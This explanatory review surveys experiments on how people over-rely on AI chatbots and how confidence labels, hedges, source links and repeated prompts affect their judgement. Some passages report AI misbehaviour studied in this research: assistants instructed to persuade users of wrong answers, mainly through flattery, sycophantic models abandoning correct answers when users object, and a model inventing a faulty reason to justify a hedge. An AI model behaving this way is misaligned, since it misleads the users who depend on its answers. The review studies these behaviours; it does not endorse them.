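These findings rely on self-reports. People who tend to rate themselves highly will do so for both their knowledge of AI and their test score, which would produce such a correlation even if knowledge of AI had no effect on anyone's judgement. An objective test of AI knowledge would help to separate these two explanations. So would giving the questionnaire to the people who worked without AI, which Fernandes and colleagues did not do.

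HIIT calls the finding a reversal of the Dunning–Kruger effect, but that effect concerns how well people perform, and self-reported AI literacy was unrelated to performance. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* presents the result as being about how much people use AI, which the questionnaire didn't measure.

### When the chatbot is almost always wrong

GPT-4o got about two-thirds of the logic questions right, so relying on it was sensible for most participants. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose six questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so relying on it would rarely help. The questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants could answer each question or decline,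 for instance by writing "I don't know".

In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups chose whether to ask for advice. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically beside every question. The last three experiments also divided participants by whether they played for money. Those who did gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

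| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
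| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered almost every question but got far fewer right than people without it. The advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right, as well as supplying answers to questions they would have skipped. Unrequested advice had the same effect, which matters because search engines now put AI summaries above their results.

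Experiment 2 also measured confidence. Without money at stake, people working alone rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with AI gave an average rating of 76 and got 10% right. They were much more overconfident than participants in the logic studies, where ChatGPT users and people working alone overestimated themselves about equally.

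Financial incentives made participants with AI only slightly more cautious. In experiment 3, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of the stakes before every question, and those with AI then declined 8% of the time instead of 2%. Those without AI declined 41% of the time. Incentives also made people ask for advice less often (4.5 times in six questions, down from 5.3) and get more questions right. Still, judging from these percentages, a typical participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for one without AI.

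Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of the stakes on how often people declined, but it didn't. Where money made people more cautious, the rate of declining rose by similar amounts with and without AI, though it started near zero in the AI groups.

The drop in "I don't know" answers was reasonable given what participants believed. Under the payment rule, answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and people with AI in experiment 2 were about 74% confident when money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that. A device that only urged people to be careful would leave the main problem, their mistaken belief, in place, because they needed a reason to think that this particular advice was bad.

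The experiments also don't show how often people should decline to answer when a chatbot is usually right. Fewer "I don't know" answers could be an improvement in that case, but Marcoccia and colleagues leave the question open. They picked the film questions because Step 3.5 Flash failed on them. The newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right.

In experiment 2, participants rated their confidence after every answer, and those without AI declined to answer about half as often as in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the rating encouraged guessing. If so, a chatbot that asks "How sure are you?" could lead people to give answers they would otherwise have held back.

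### Whether experience corrects the mistake

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn to distrust a bad chatbot if they use it for longer. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and gave updated answers. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and used the fifth to measure how far people still followed it.

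When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they did not learn to distrust the unhelpful assistant, even after four conversations in which it was always wrong. It persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

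People relied heavily on the helpful assistant from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. They were no better at resisting false claims than true ones unless they had been very confident in their first answer. This fits the theory that reflection helps people who already know something relevant.

These assistants were instructed to persuade, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, so ordinary chatbots may be less convincing when they are wrong. The feedback also taught people whether an assistant was generally reliable, which is fairly easy to learn. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten poses a harder problem, because feedback would correctly teach users to trust it without making them better at noticing its wrong answers. Outside the laboratory, the law student would learn that the farm wasn't in Polk County only by looking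 it up.

### Plans with missing steps

People often use chatbots for work that has no single right answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had participants plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7, before and after planning each event. Everyone who received advice for an event got the same GPT-4 content, from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step.

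In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it 81% of the time. People asked more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves. More than half of the plans they then submitted scored at least 80% on a measure of how closely their text matched the advice.

Plans made with advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, twice as many as plans made without it (27%). But only 15% of them included the step that the researchers had removed, compared with 30% of the plans by people who had declined advice. Reading a list seems to have kept people from thinking of what wasn't on it. A missing step is especially hard to catch, because every sentence in the list can be true. (GPT-4 also scored the plans, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement.)

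Colombatto and colleagues also looked at whether people with more confidence in themselves wrote more complete plans. Among those who asked for advice, the more confident people wrote slightly less complete plans. Advice seemed to disrupt people's sense of how well they would do.

The second study randomly assigned its 300 participants, rather than letting them choose, to receive advice on the second and third events or to plan alone throughout. More confident people wrote somewhat more complete plans, and advice made no detectable difference to that link. The disruption in the first study may therefore have come from the kind of people who ask for advice, or from the act of choosing it. As in the logic studies, the apparent harm to self-assessment faded with a better comparison group. But the blind spot remained, as people who received advice included 18% of the removed steps (three per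 event this time), compared with 25% for those without it.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice also made people more confident in themselves, but the evidence is weak. The two groups ended with the same average self-confidence, although advice raised it slightly in people who started out unsure and lowered it slightly in those who started out sure. The rise in confidence in the AI was clearer, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither change carried over to the fourth event, which everyone planned alone.

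People can misjudge their use of AI as well as its results. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants chose whether to use an AI model for each of four tasks. They used it more often than people had predicted, and the gap was larger for easy versions of the tasks, where the experiment found no evidence that AI saved time or effort. If people don't notice how readily they turn to AI, a device that relies on them to decide when they need help is less likely to work well.

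### What a more accurate chatbot would do to the gap

GPT-4o is far behind the models people use now, and a better model would change the measured bias even if users judged their work no better. In the first logic study, people scored about 0.7 of a question below the AI alone. If that gap stayed the same with better models, people's scores would rise, even if their average estimate stayed at 16.5.

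| AI's score alone (of 20) | Users' score | Bias if the estimate stays at 16.5 | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.65 (GPT-4o) | 13.0 | +3.5 | +7.0 |
| 16 | 15.3 | +1.2 | +4.7 |
| 18 | 17.3 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| 19 | 18.3 | −1.8 | +1.7 |

The bias would reach zero when the AI alone got about 17 questions right, and beyond that people would underestimate their scores. Their estimates would probably rise too, as they came to expect more of the chatbot. But even if everyone estimated a perfect 20, users of a model that scored 19 could overestimate by only 1.7 questions on average, half the overestimate that Fernandes and colleagues measured.

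Some evidence suggests that users' confidence varies much less than their accuracy. ChatGPT users in the second logic study were about 85% confident and 67% correct. Participants given wrong advice about films, with no money at stake, were 76% confident and 10% correct. Accuracy differed by 57 points between the two groups and confidence by only 9, although the comparison is rough because the tasks and people were different. If an AI answer makes people about equally confident whatever its quality, their bias depends mostly on how often the AI is right.

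A smaller bias would not mean that people had become better at finding errors, and their sensitivity would become harder to measure. If a person gets 19 answers right and one wrong, their AUC depends entirely on how their confidence in the wrong answer compares with their confidence in the others. If they get all 20 right, their AUC can't be calculated. To measure sensitivity with current models, researchers will need many more questions per person, or questions hard enough that the model still gets many of them wrong.

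## Experiments on what the chatbot shows: confidence, wording and sources

In the logic and film studies, people had little besides their own knowledge to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. A language model produces information about its own uncertainty that users normally don't see. Developers can show users this information, for example as a percentage or a hedge, or add links that let them check the answer. In experiments, these cues easily change how much people believe an answer but do less to help them identify wrong answers.

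### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, developers can calculate the model's confidence in each answer by taking the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescaling them to add up to 100%. If the model gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.15, and C and D 0.075 each, the total is 0.75, so its confidence in A is 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 60%.

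A model's confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because different strings of tokens can give the same answer, such as "Polk County" and "the farm was in Polk County". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) therefore showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true".

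Developers can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. One version of this method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that have meaning i. Suppose the law student's chatbot answers the question about the farm ten times. If it names Polk County nine times and Faulkner County once, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it names five different counties twice each, the entropy is 2.32 bits. The method treats low entropy as high confidence, so it would report high confidence in the first case, even though nine of the ten answers are wrong.

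The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to prompt it for one, either as a percentage or in words. This works without access to the model's probabilities, but Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting estimates are less accurate than those taken from the probabilities.

Each of these methods measures how firmly the model settles on an answer, but models sometimes settle firmly on wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) suspect that no method will fully remove this problem, because the model often lacks the information needed to recognise an error.

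### How much a cue can achieve

A model's confidence, like a person's, can be measured for bias and sensitivity. Its sensitivity limits how well a cue based on it can separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published measurements on factual questions and found that the AUC of models' confidence mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. These measurements come from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so current models may do better.

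An AUC in that range is far better than guessing but too low to filter out most errors without also losing many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and withholds its lowest-confidence answers until its error rate falls to 5%. With an AUC of 0.71, it withholds 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it still withholds about 28%, and that share falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches 0.95.

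They therefore recommend that models give doubtful answers with a hedge that reflects the model's actual uncertainty. This keeps the right answers available, but the user has to sort them from the wrong ones. A user with no other information can't do this more accurately than the hedges allow.

How much a confidence label helps depends on what the user can do about a doubtful answer. In the earlier set of 20 legal questions, the chatbot gets 14 right and 6 wrong. Suppose it marks 8 answers "low confidence", 4 of them right and 4 wrong, which gives the label an AUC of 0.69. As before, the student guesses correctly half the time and finds the right answer 90% of the time by looking it up in a law library.

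| What the student does | Expected score (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 14.0 |
| Replaces the 8 marked answers with guesses | 14.0 |
| Looks up 8 answers chosen at random | 15.6 |
| Looks up the 8 marked answers | 17.2 |
| Looks up all 20 answers | 18.0 |

The label does not help a student who can only guess, because the marked answers are right as often as the student's guesses. A student who can make eight searches in a library gains 1.6 more marks from them with the label than without it.

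### What models know and what people think they know

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model's ordinary prose conveys its confidence to users. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

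In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' normal explanations and were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' hidden confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Another 179 people judged these explanations, and their confidence in the answers closely followed how sure the wording sounded.

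| AUC for the model's answers | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People who saw normal explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People who saw wording that matched the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between people and models. It also brought people's estimates closer to the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups judgements by stated confidence and averages the difference between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. For GPT-3.5, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.15. This is the clearest evidence in this section that a cue can improve sensitivity as well as correct bias.

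But no participant used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence. The researchers showed each question with all three wordings, each to different people, then kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and "sure" when it was above 75%. They chose these cut-offs to give good results on the same data, which inflates the result somewhat. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for normal explanations. This method also can't show whether people who used such a chatbot for a while would learn how far to trust each phrase.

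The gain in sensitivity did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Even where the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' answers were no more accurate than before. They had a better idea of which answers were doubtful but had no better answers to give.

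Longer explanations made people more confident in the chatbot's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Confidence rose with each increase in length. Across the three models, people's average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results fit the theory that people take fluent, lengthy prose as a sign that an answer is correct.

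Making a model sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. When GPT-3.5 was asked to justify its doubts about a correct answer to a physics question, it wrote that two carts that had stuck together might have different velocities. The hedge might have been useful, but having to justify it led the model to make up a bad reason.

### Hedging in the first person

Wording matters because people act very differently on phrases that look similar. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a simulated trivia task to record how often people relied on an answer introduced by each of many phrases.

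| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the overall range is wide. The phrase "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, worked as well as "I'm fairly sure".

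Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on people who could also look things up. They gave 404 people, split into four groups, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies. Half of the answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

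People who saw AI answers without hedges got 64% of the questions right, compared with 68% for those who saw impersonal hedges and 73% for those who saw first-person ones. Only the first-person improvement was statistically significant. The group without AI did best, at 74%, because they searched the internet 93% of the time, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers.

| Share of questions people got right | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
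|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

Hedges reduced overreliance, but people still accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers. The group that saw first-person hedges also caught more of the wrong answers that came without a hedge (44%) than people whose AI never hedged (33%). Seeing hedges on some answers may have made them more careful with all of them, although these breakdowns are exploratory and the difference could be due to chance. The same group was less willing to use the system in future, rating their intention to do so at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 in the group that saw no hedges.

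Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges helped by making people check more. Participants reported basing their answer on their own internet search 34% of the time with a first-person hedge, compared with 23% without one. Such a hedge works like the warning banner in the earlier example, except that it appears on only some answers.

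Whether random hedging helps therefore depends on how often the AI is right. In the impersonal group, hedges lowered people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 15 when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a better chatbot, these hedges would do harm overall if it was right more than about 57% of the time. The corresponding figures for first-person hedges were 3 and 8 points, so they would do harm above about 74%. With a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, the impersonal hedge would lower people's accuracy by 9 points and the first-person hedge by 2. Developers of accurate chatbots therefore need hedges that appear mostly on wrong answers, rather than hedges that merely encourage caution.

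### Explanations, links and contradictions

Source links let users check an answer instead of relying on the model's confidence cue. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared links with explanations, the supporting details that chatbots usually add to an answer. They asked 308 people eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each participant saw some answers alone, some with an explanation, some with three links, and some with both.

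The last column of the table estimates how people would have done if Theta had been right 90% of the time and they had reacted to its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's score | Score if the AI were 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
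| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, whereas links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is the goal of calibrating trust. The effect was modest, though. Even with links alone, people accepted right answers only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. They were poor at telling the two apart to begin with, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible.

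Links alone gave the best score in the experiment, but with a more accurate chatbot, adding an explanation would give a higher score, because people would lose more by rejecting right answers. Kim and colleagues make the same point. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, people could score 90% by accepting every answer. None of the four displays would bring them near that score, although they would probably trust a more accurate chatbot more.

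The links worked even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. People opened a link on only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may reflect who they were or which questions they found suspicious. After opening a source, people still went along with 63% of the wrong answers.

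Links also made people more confident in their final answers. On questions the AI got wrong, average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Some participants said they found answers more credible simply because they came with sources. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate, so people who followed them could find the truth. Invented or irrelevant links could reassure people just as much without helping them correct an error.

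*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research, including a 2026 fact-checking experiment by Warren, Sun and others in which people had to decide whether claims were true. Putting the evidence inside the reply, behind buttons that opened it on the spot, could make people engage with it more.

Three of the twelve explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this set a contradiction always indicated a wrong answer. But most wrong answers came without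 one, and most people missed or ignored the contradictions that did appear. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, the difference in acceptance may also be partly due to the questions themselves.

A model's explanation can help people predict what the model will say without helping them judge whether an answer is right. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a model's answer to a question and asked them to predict its answer to a variation. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the variation whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted better when they had read the model's explanation, but the model's answers to both questions could still be wrong.

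### Five indicators on one reply

Warren and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer, while others saw a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day or a starting dose of labetalol five times too high.

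The screenshot had either no indicator or one of five:

- a label under the reply reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons together with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that few sources gave the same instructions

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot.

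People could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and of wrong ones at 3.63. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a person who saw a right answer would have rated it higher than a person who saw a wrong one about 55% of the time, where 50% would be chance. (This compares different people, so it isn't quite the AUC used elsewhere.)

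The type of indicator made almost no difference to perceived accuracy. It explained about 0.2% of the variation, and no two displays differed reliably once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Trust varied slightly more, and was a little higher with confidence labels and source icons than with percentages. This may be because percentages are ambiguous, since people the same researchers interviewed disagreed about what a percentage measured.

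These comparisons understate what confidence indicators do, because they average the high-confidence and low-confidence versions of each. If a high label raises ratings and a low one lowers them, the two effects cancel out. Warren and colleagues also compared the two versions directly, among people who saw any confidence indicator:

| Average perceived accuracy (1 to 5) | |
|---|---|
| High confidence shown | 3.77 |
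| Low confidence shown | 3.62 |
| Answer actually right | 3.77 |
| Answer actually wrong | 3.62 |

The confidence label shifted people's ratings by as much as the answer's correctness did, though both effects were small, each accounting for about 0.7% of the variation. The researchers had put high and low confidence labels on right and wrong answers alike, so they carried no information about correctness. The labels shifted ratings by similar amounts whether the answer was right or wrong, and did not help people tell the difference.

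In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics, although participants gave the medical answers lower ratings. Warren and colleagues still suggest that confidence indicators work less well on medical questions, where people want them most.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy matters most to users. But people who already know whether an answer is right don't need an indicator to help them judge it, so the result is weak evidence of how useful indicators are when people don't know.

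Trust also fell further, on average, among people who had seen high confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that developers should set confidence indicators conservatively. But people who saw high confidence had started out more favourable, so their trust had more room to fall. A cautious indicator may protect a chatbot's reputation but mark more of its right answers as doubtful.

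The experiment shows how a single screenshot affects first impressions. Participants had no task to complete and couldn't open the sources or learn over several answers whether the indicator was reliable. The indicators were unrelated to whether the answers were correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether an accurate indicator would help. Steyvers and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They found that matched wording improves people's judgements of answers but not their choices when they lack knowledge of their own.

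### Highlighting doubtful passages

A single confidence label doesn't suit a long reply, which may be right in most places and wrong in one. If the chatbot wrote the law student a page about *Loveless v. Diehl* and labeled it "medium confidence", the student wouldn't know from the label to check the county. Highlighting the passages where the model's confidence is lowest could point the student to it.

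In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared highlighting, a disclaimer about relying on the AI, and replies that left the answer implicit. Participants answered questions from the law school admission test and estimated quantities. According to a summary by Warren and colleagues, highlighting reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject right answers.

The estimation task suggests why. The researchers measured the weight people gave to the AI's advice, meaning how far they moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first says 100, sees the AI's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has given it a weight of 0.5. Highlighting and the disclaimer each reduced the number of people who adopted the AI's figure almost completely. A disclaimer can't show which part of a reply is wrong, so highlighting may work at least partly by making people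 warier in general. Bo and colleagues also found that results from one task might not carry over to the other.

Highlights may work better when they point to something the user can act on. In a 2025 study reviewed by Warren and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted the parts of AI-written code that programmers were likely to edit, and the programmers finished their tasks faster. The programmers could test or rewrite a highlighted line, whereas a person estimating an unfamiliar quantity could only move back towards their own guess.

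## Experiments on longer exchanges: more prompts, questions and delays

Instead of adding confidence labels or source links to a single reply, designers can lengthen the exchange, for instance by requiring more than one prompt. Fernandes and colleagues at Aalto University, who ran the logic studies, suggested that this could help users monitor how well they are doing. They left the idea for future research, because their own studies required only one prompt per question.

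### How many prompts people sent

The preprint's logs for the first logic study contain 11,944 prompts for 4,920 attempts at a question (246 people with 20 questions each), or about 2.4 prompts per attempt. This seems to contradict press accounts, which say that people usually sent one prompt per question and accepted the reply.

Most of those prompts were copies of the question, an average of 1.8 per attempt. Fernandes and colleagues used a measure of text similarity to remove the copies, which left 3,074 prompts, or about 0.6 per attempt. These included greetings, requests for clarification, questions about particular answer options and questions about how confident ChatGPT was.

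People may have pasted the same problem more than once, perhaps first with the answer options and then without them. A few may also have had long conversations. If 70% of attempts had only one prompt, for example, the other 30% would need to average 5.8 prompts to produce the overall figure. The preprint doesn't report how many attempts had only one prompt, but either explanation would fit the press account that people mostly gave the chatbot the problem and took its answer.

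People used an average of 2.4 prompts and still overestimated their scores by 3.5 questions. If a chatbot required two prompts, users could comply by pasting the question twice.

Participants also described how they had used ChatGPT, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into groups. Some people wrote about ChatGPT as a partner, using phrases such as "we did this".

| How people described using ChatGPT | People | Score (of 20) | Estimated score | Bias |
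|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on it heavily | 145 | 13.0 | 16.8 | +3.8 |
| Worked with it as a partner | 31 | 13.1 | 18.2 | +5.1 |
| Used it to check their own answers | 53 | 13.3 | 16.3 | +3.0 |

(The figures for the 53 people who checked their own answers correct what looks like a slip in the preprint, which gives their average score as 10.5. Fifty-three whole-number scores can't average exactly 10.5, but they can average the 13.302 printed in the next row.)

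People who treated ChatGPT as a partner overestimated their scores the most. This group was small, its members chose to work this way, and the preprint doesn't report how many prompts each group sent. The comparison therefore can't show that collaboration makes self-assessment worse, though it gives no sign of improvement.

### What a second prompt can tell a user

Suppose the law student asks the chatbot again which county the farm was in, and it repeats its first answer. How much should this reassure the student? That depends on how often the chatbot repeats its right answers and how often it repeats its wrong ones. If its first answers are right 70% of the time and it repeats 90% of the right ones, then:

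chance that a repeated answer is right = (0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × w)

Here w is the share of wrong answers that the chatbot repeats. The table shows what happens to 100 first answers, 70 of them right, for two values of w.

| | Chatbot repeats 80% of wrong answers | Chatbot repeats 30% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers repeated | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong answers repeated | 24 | 9 |
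| Chance that a repeated answer is right | 72% | 87.5% |
| Chance that the first answer was right if the chatbot changes it | 54% | 25% |
| AUC of repetition as a cue | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Asking again is a useful test if the chatbot seldom repeats its mistakes, but if it repeats most of them, hearing "Polk County" twice should raise the student's confidence by only two percentage points.

With some models, a repeated answer is only slightly more likely to be right than a first answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions, and it got 119 right. Tran then told it to answer again, changing its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. The model corrected none of its 81 errors, repeating 67 of them word for word, and changed five right answers to wrong ones. Even if it repeated all 114 of the remaining right answers, its repeated answers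 were right at most 63% of the time, compared with 59.5% for its first answers.

The instruction discouraged changes, but simply asking "Again, briefly" did little better, correcting four errors and losing 12 right answers. After the original instruction, continued asking had corrected only three of the 81 errors by the tenth turn. Starting a new chat corrected none. Across twelve combinations of model and question set, asking again corrected between 0 and 11 answers per 200 questions.

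*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent errors" for the most persistent of these mistakes, which are wrong answers that have the same meaning as all 15 further answers researchers draw from the model. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), which summarises this work, semantic entropy, the measure of spread described earlier, detected inconsistent errors with an AUC of 0.88 but self-consistent ones with an AUC of only 0.46. It also reports that step-by-step reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. If that holds for the reasoning models people now use, getting the same answer from them repeatedly may be weaker evidence that the answer is right.

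Larger models make self-consistent errors too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that 28% of the cases examined with GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, were confidently wrong for everyone who ran the test. Some of those questions may have had faulty answer keys, and the model's bias toward certain answer letters may also explain part of the agreement.

A second prompt can be more informative if it lets the model abstain. When Tran told Qwen2.5-7B to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident, the model withdrew 94% of the wrong answers that remained after the first repeat and 62% of the right ones. That left about 43 right answers and 5 wrong ones, raising the share that were right from 58% to about 90%. The student would have to look up the withdrawn answers, including many that were right, but would at least know which ones to check.

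### When the user objects

Users often challenge an answer instead of repeating the question. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with its user, and researchers usually measure it by counting the right answers a model abandons under pressure. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, also counted the wrong answers that models corrected after a challenge. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and Lee responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

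If a model is right on a share a of its first answers, drops a share k of the right ones and corrects a share c of the wrong ones, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

A challenge therefore raises accuracy only when a is below the break-even accuracy, c ÷ (c + k). The table applies Lee's rule to several results, including those for two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), which tested simple, emotional, social and authoritative challenges.

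| Model and study | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, long replies (Lee) | 14% | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B, short replies (Lee) | 8% | 12% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "I think that's wrong" (Tran) | 60% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen and Llama models (*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*) | 42–43% | 12.5–14% | 23–25% |

Qwen3-4B got 66% of the questions right at first, so the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points when replies could run to 1,024 tokens. That limit gave the model room to work through most problems again. When Lee capped replies at 96 tokens, accuracy fell slightly. Tran's trivia questions called for short replies, and more reasoning may not help a model that lacks the fact. Much as with people, a second look seems to work best on problems that a model can solve but got wrong the first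 time.

With the long replies, users could also use the challenge to judge how far to trust the answer. When Qwen3-4B kept its answer, it was right at least 75% of the time, compared with at most 62% when it switched. A switch is therefore a reason to look the answer up rather than believe the new one.

The more accurate a model is, the more right answers it can lose when users challenge it. If a model that was right 90% of the time reacted to challenges as Qwen3-4B did, objecting to 100 answers would remove 12 right ones and correct 4 wrong ones. Lee and Tran tested much smaller models than the leading chatbots use, so the actual rates may be quite different. But the calculation shows why requiring users to always challenge the first answer could do harm.

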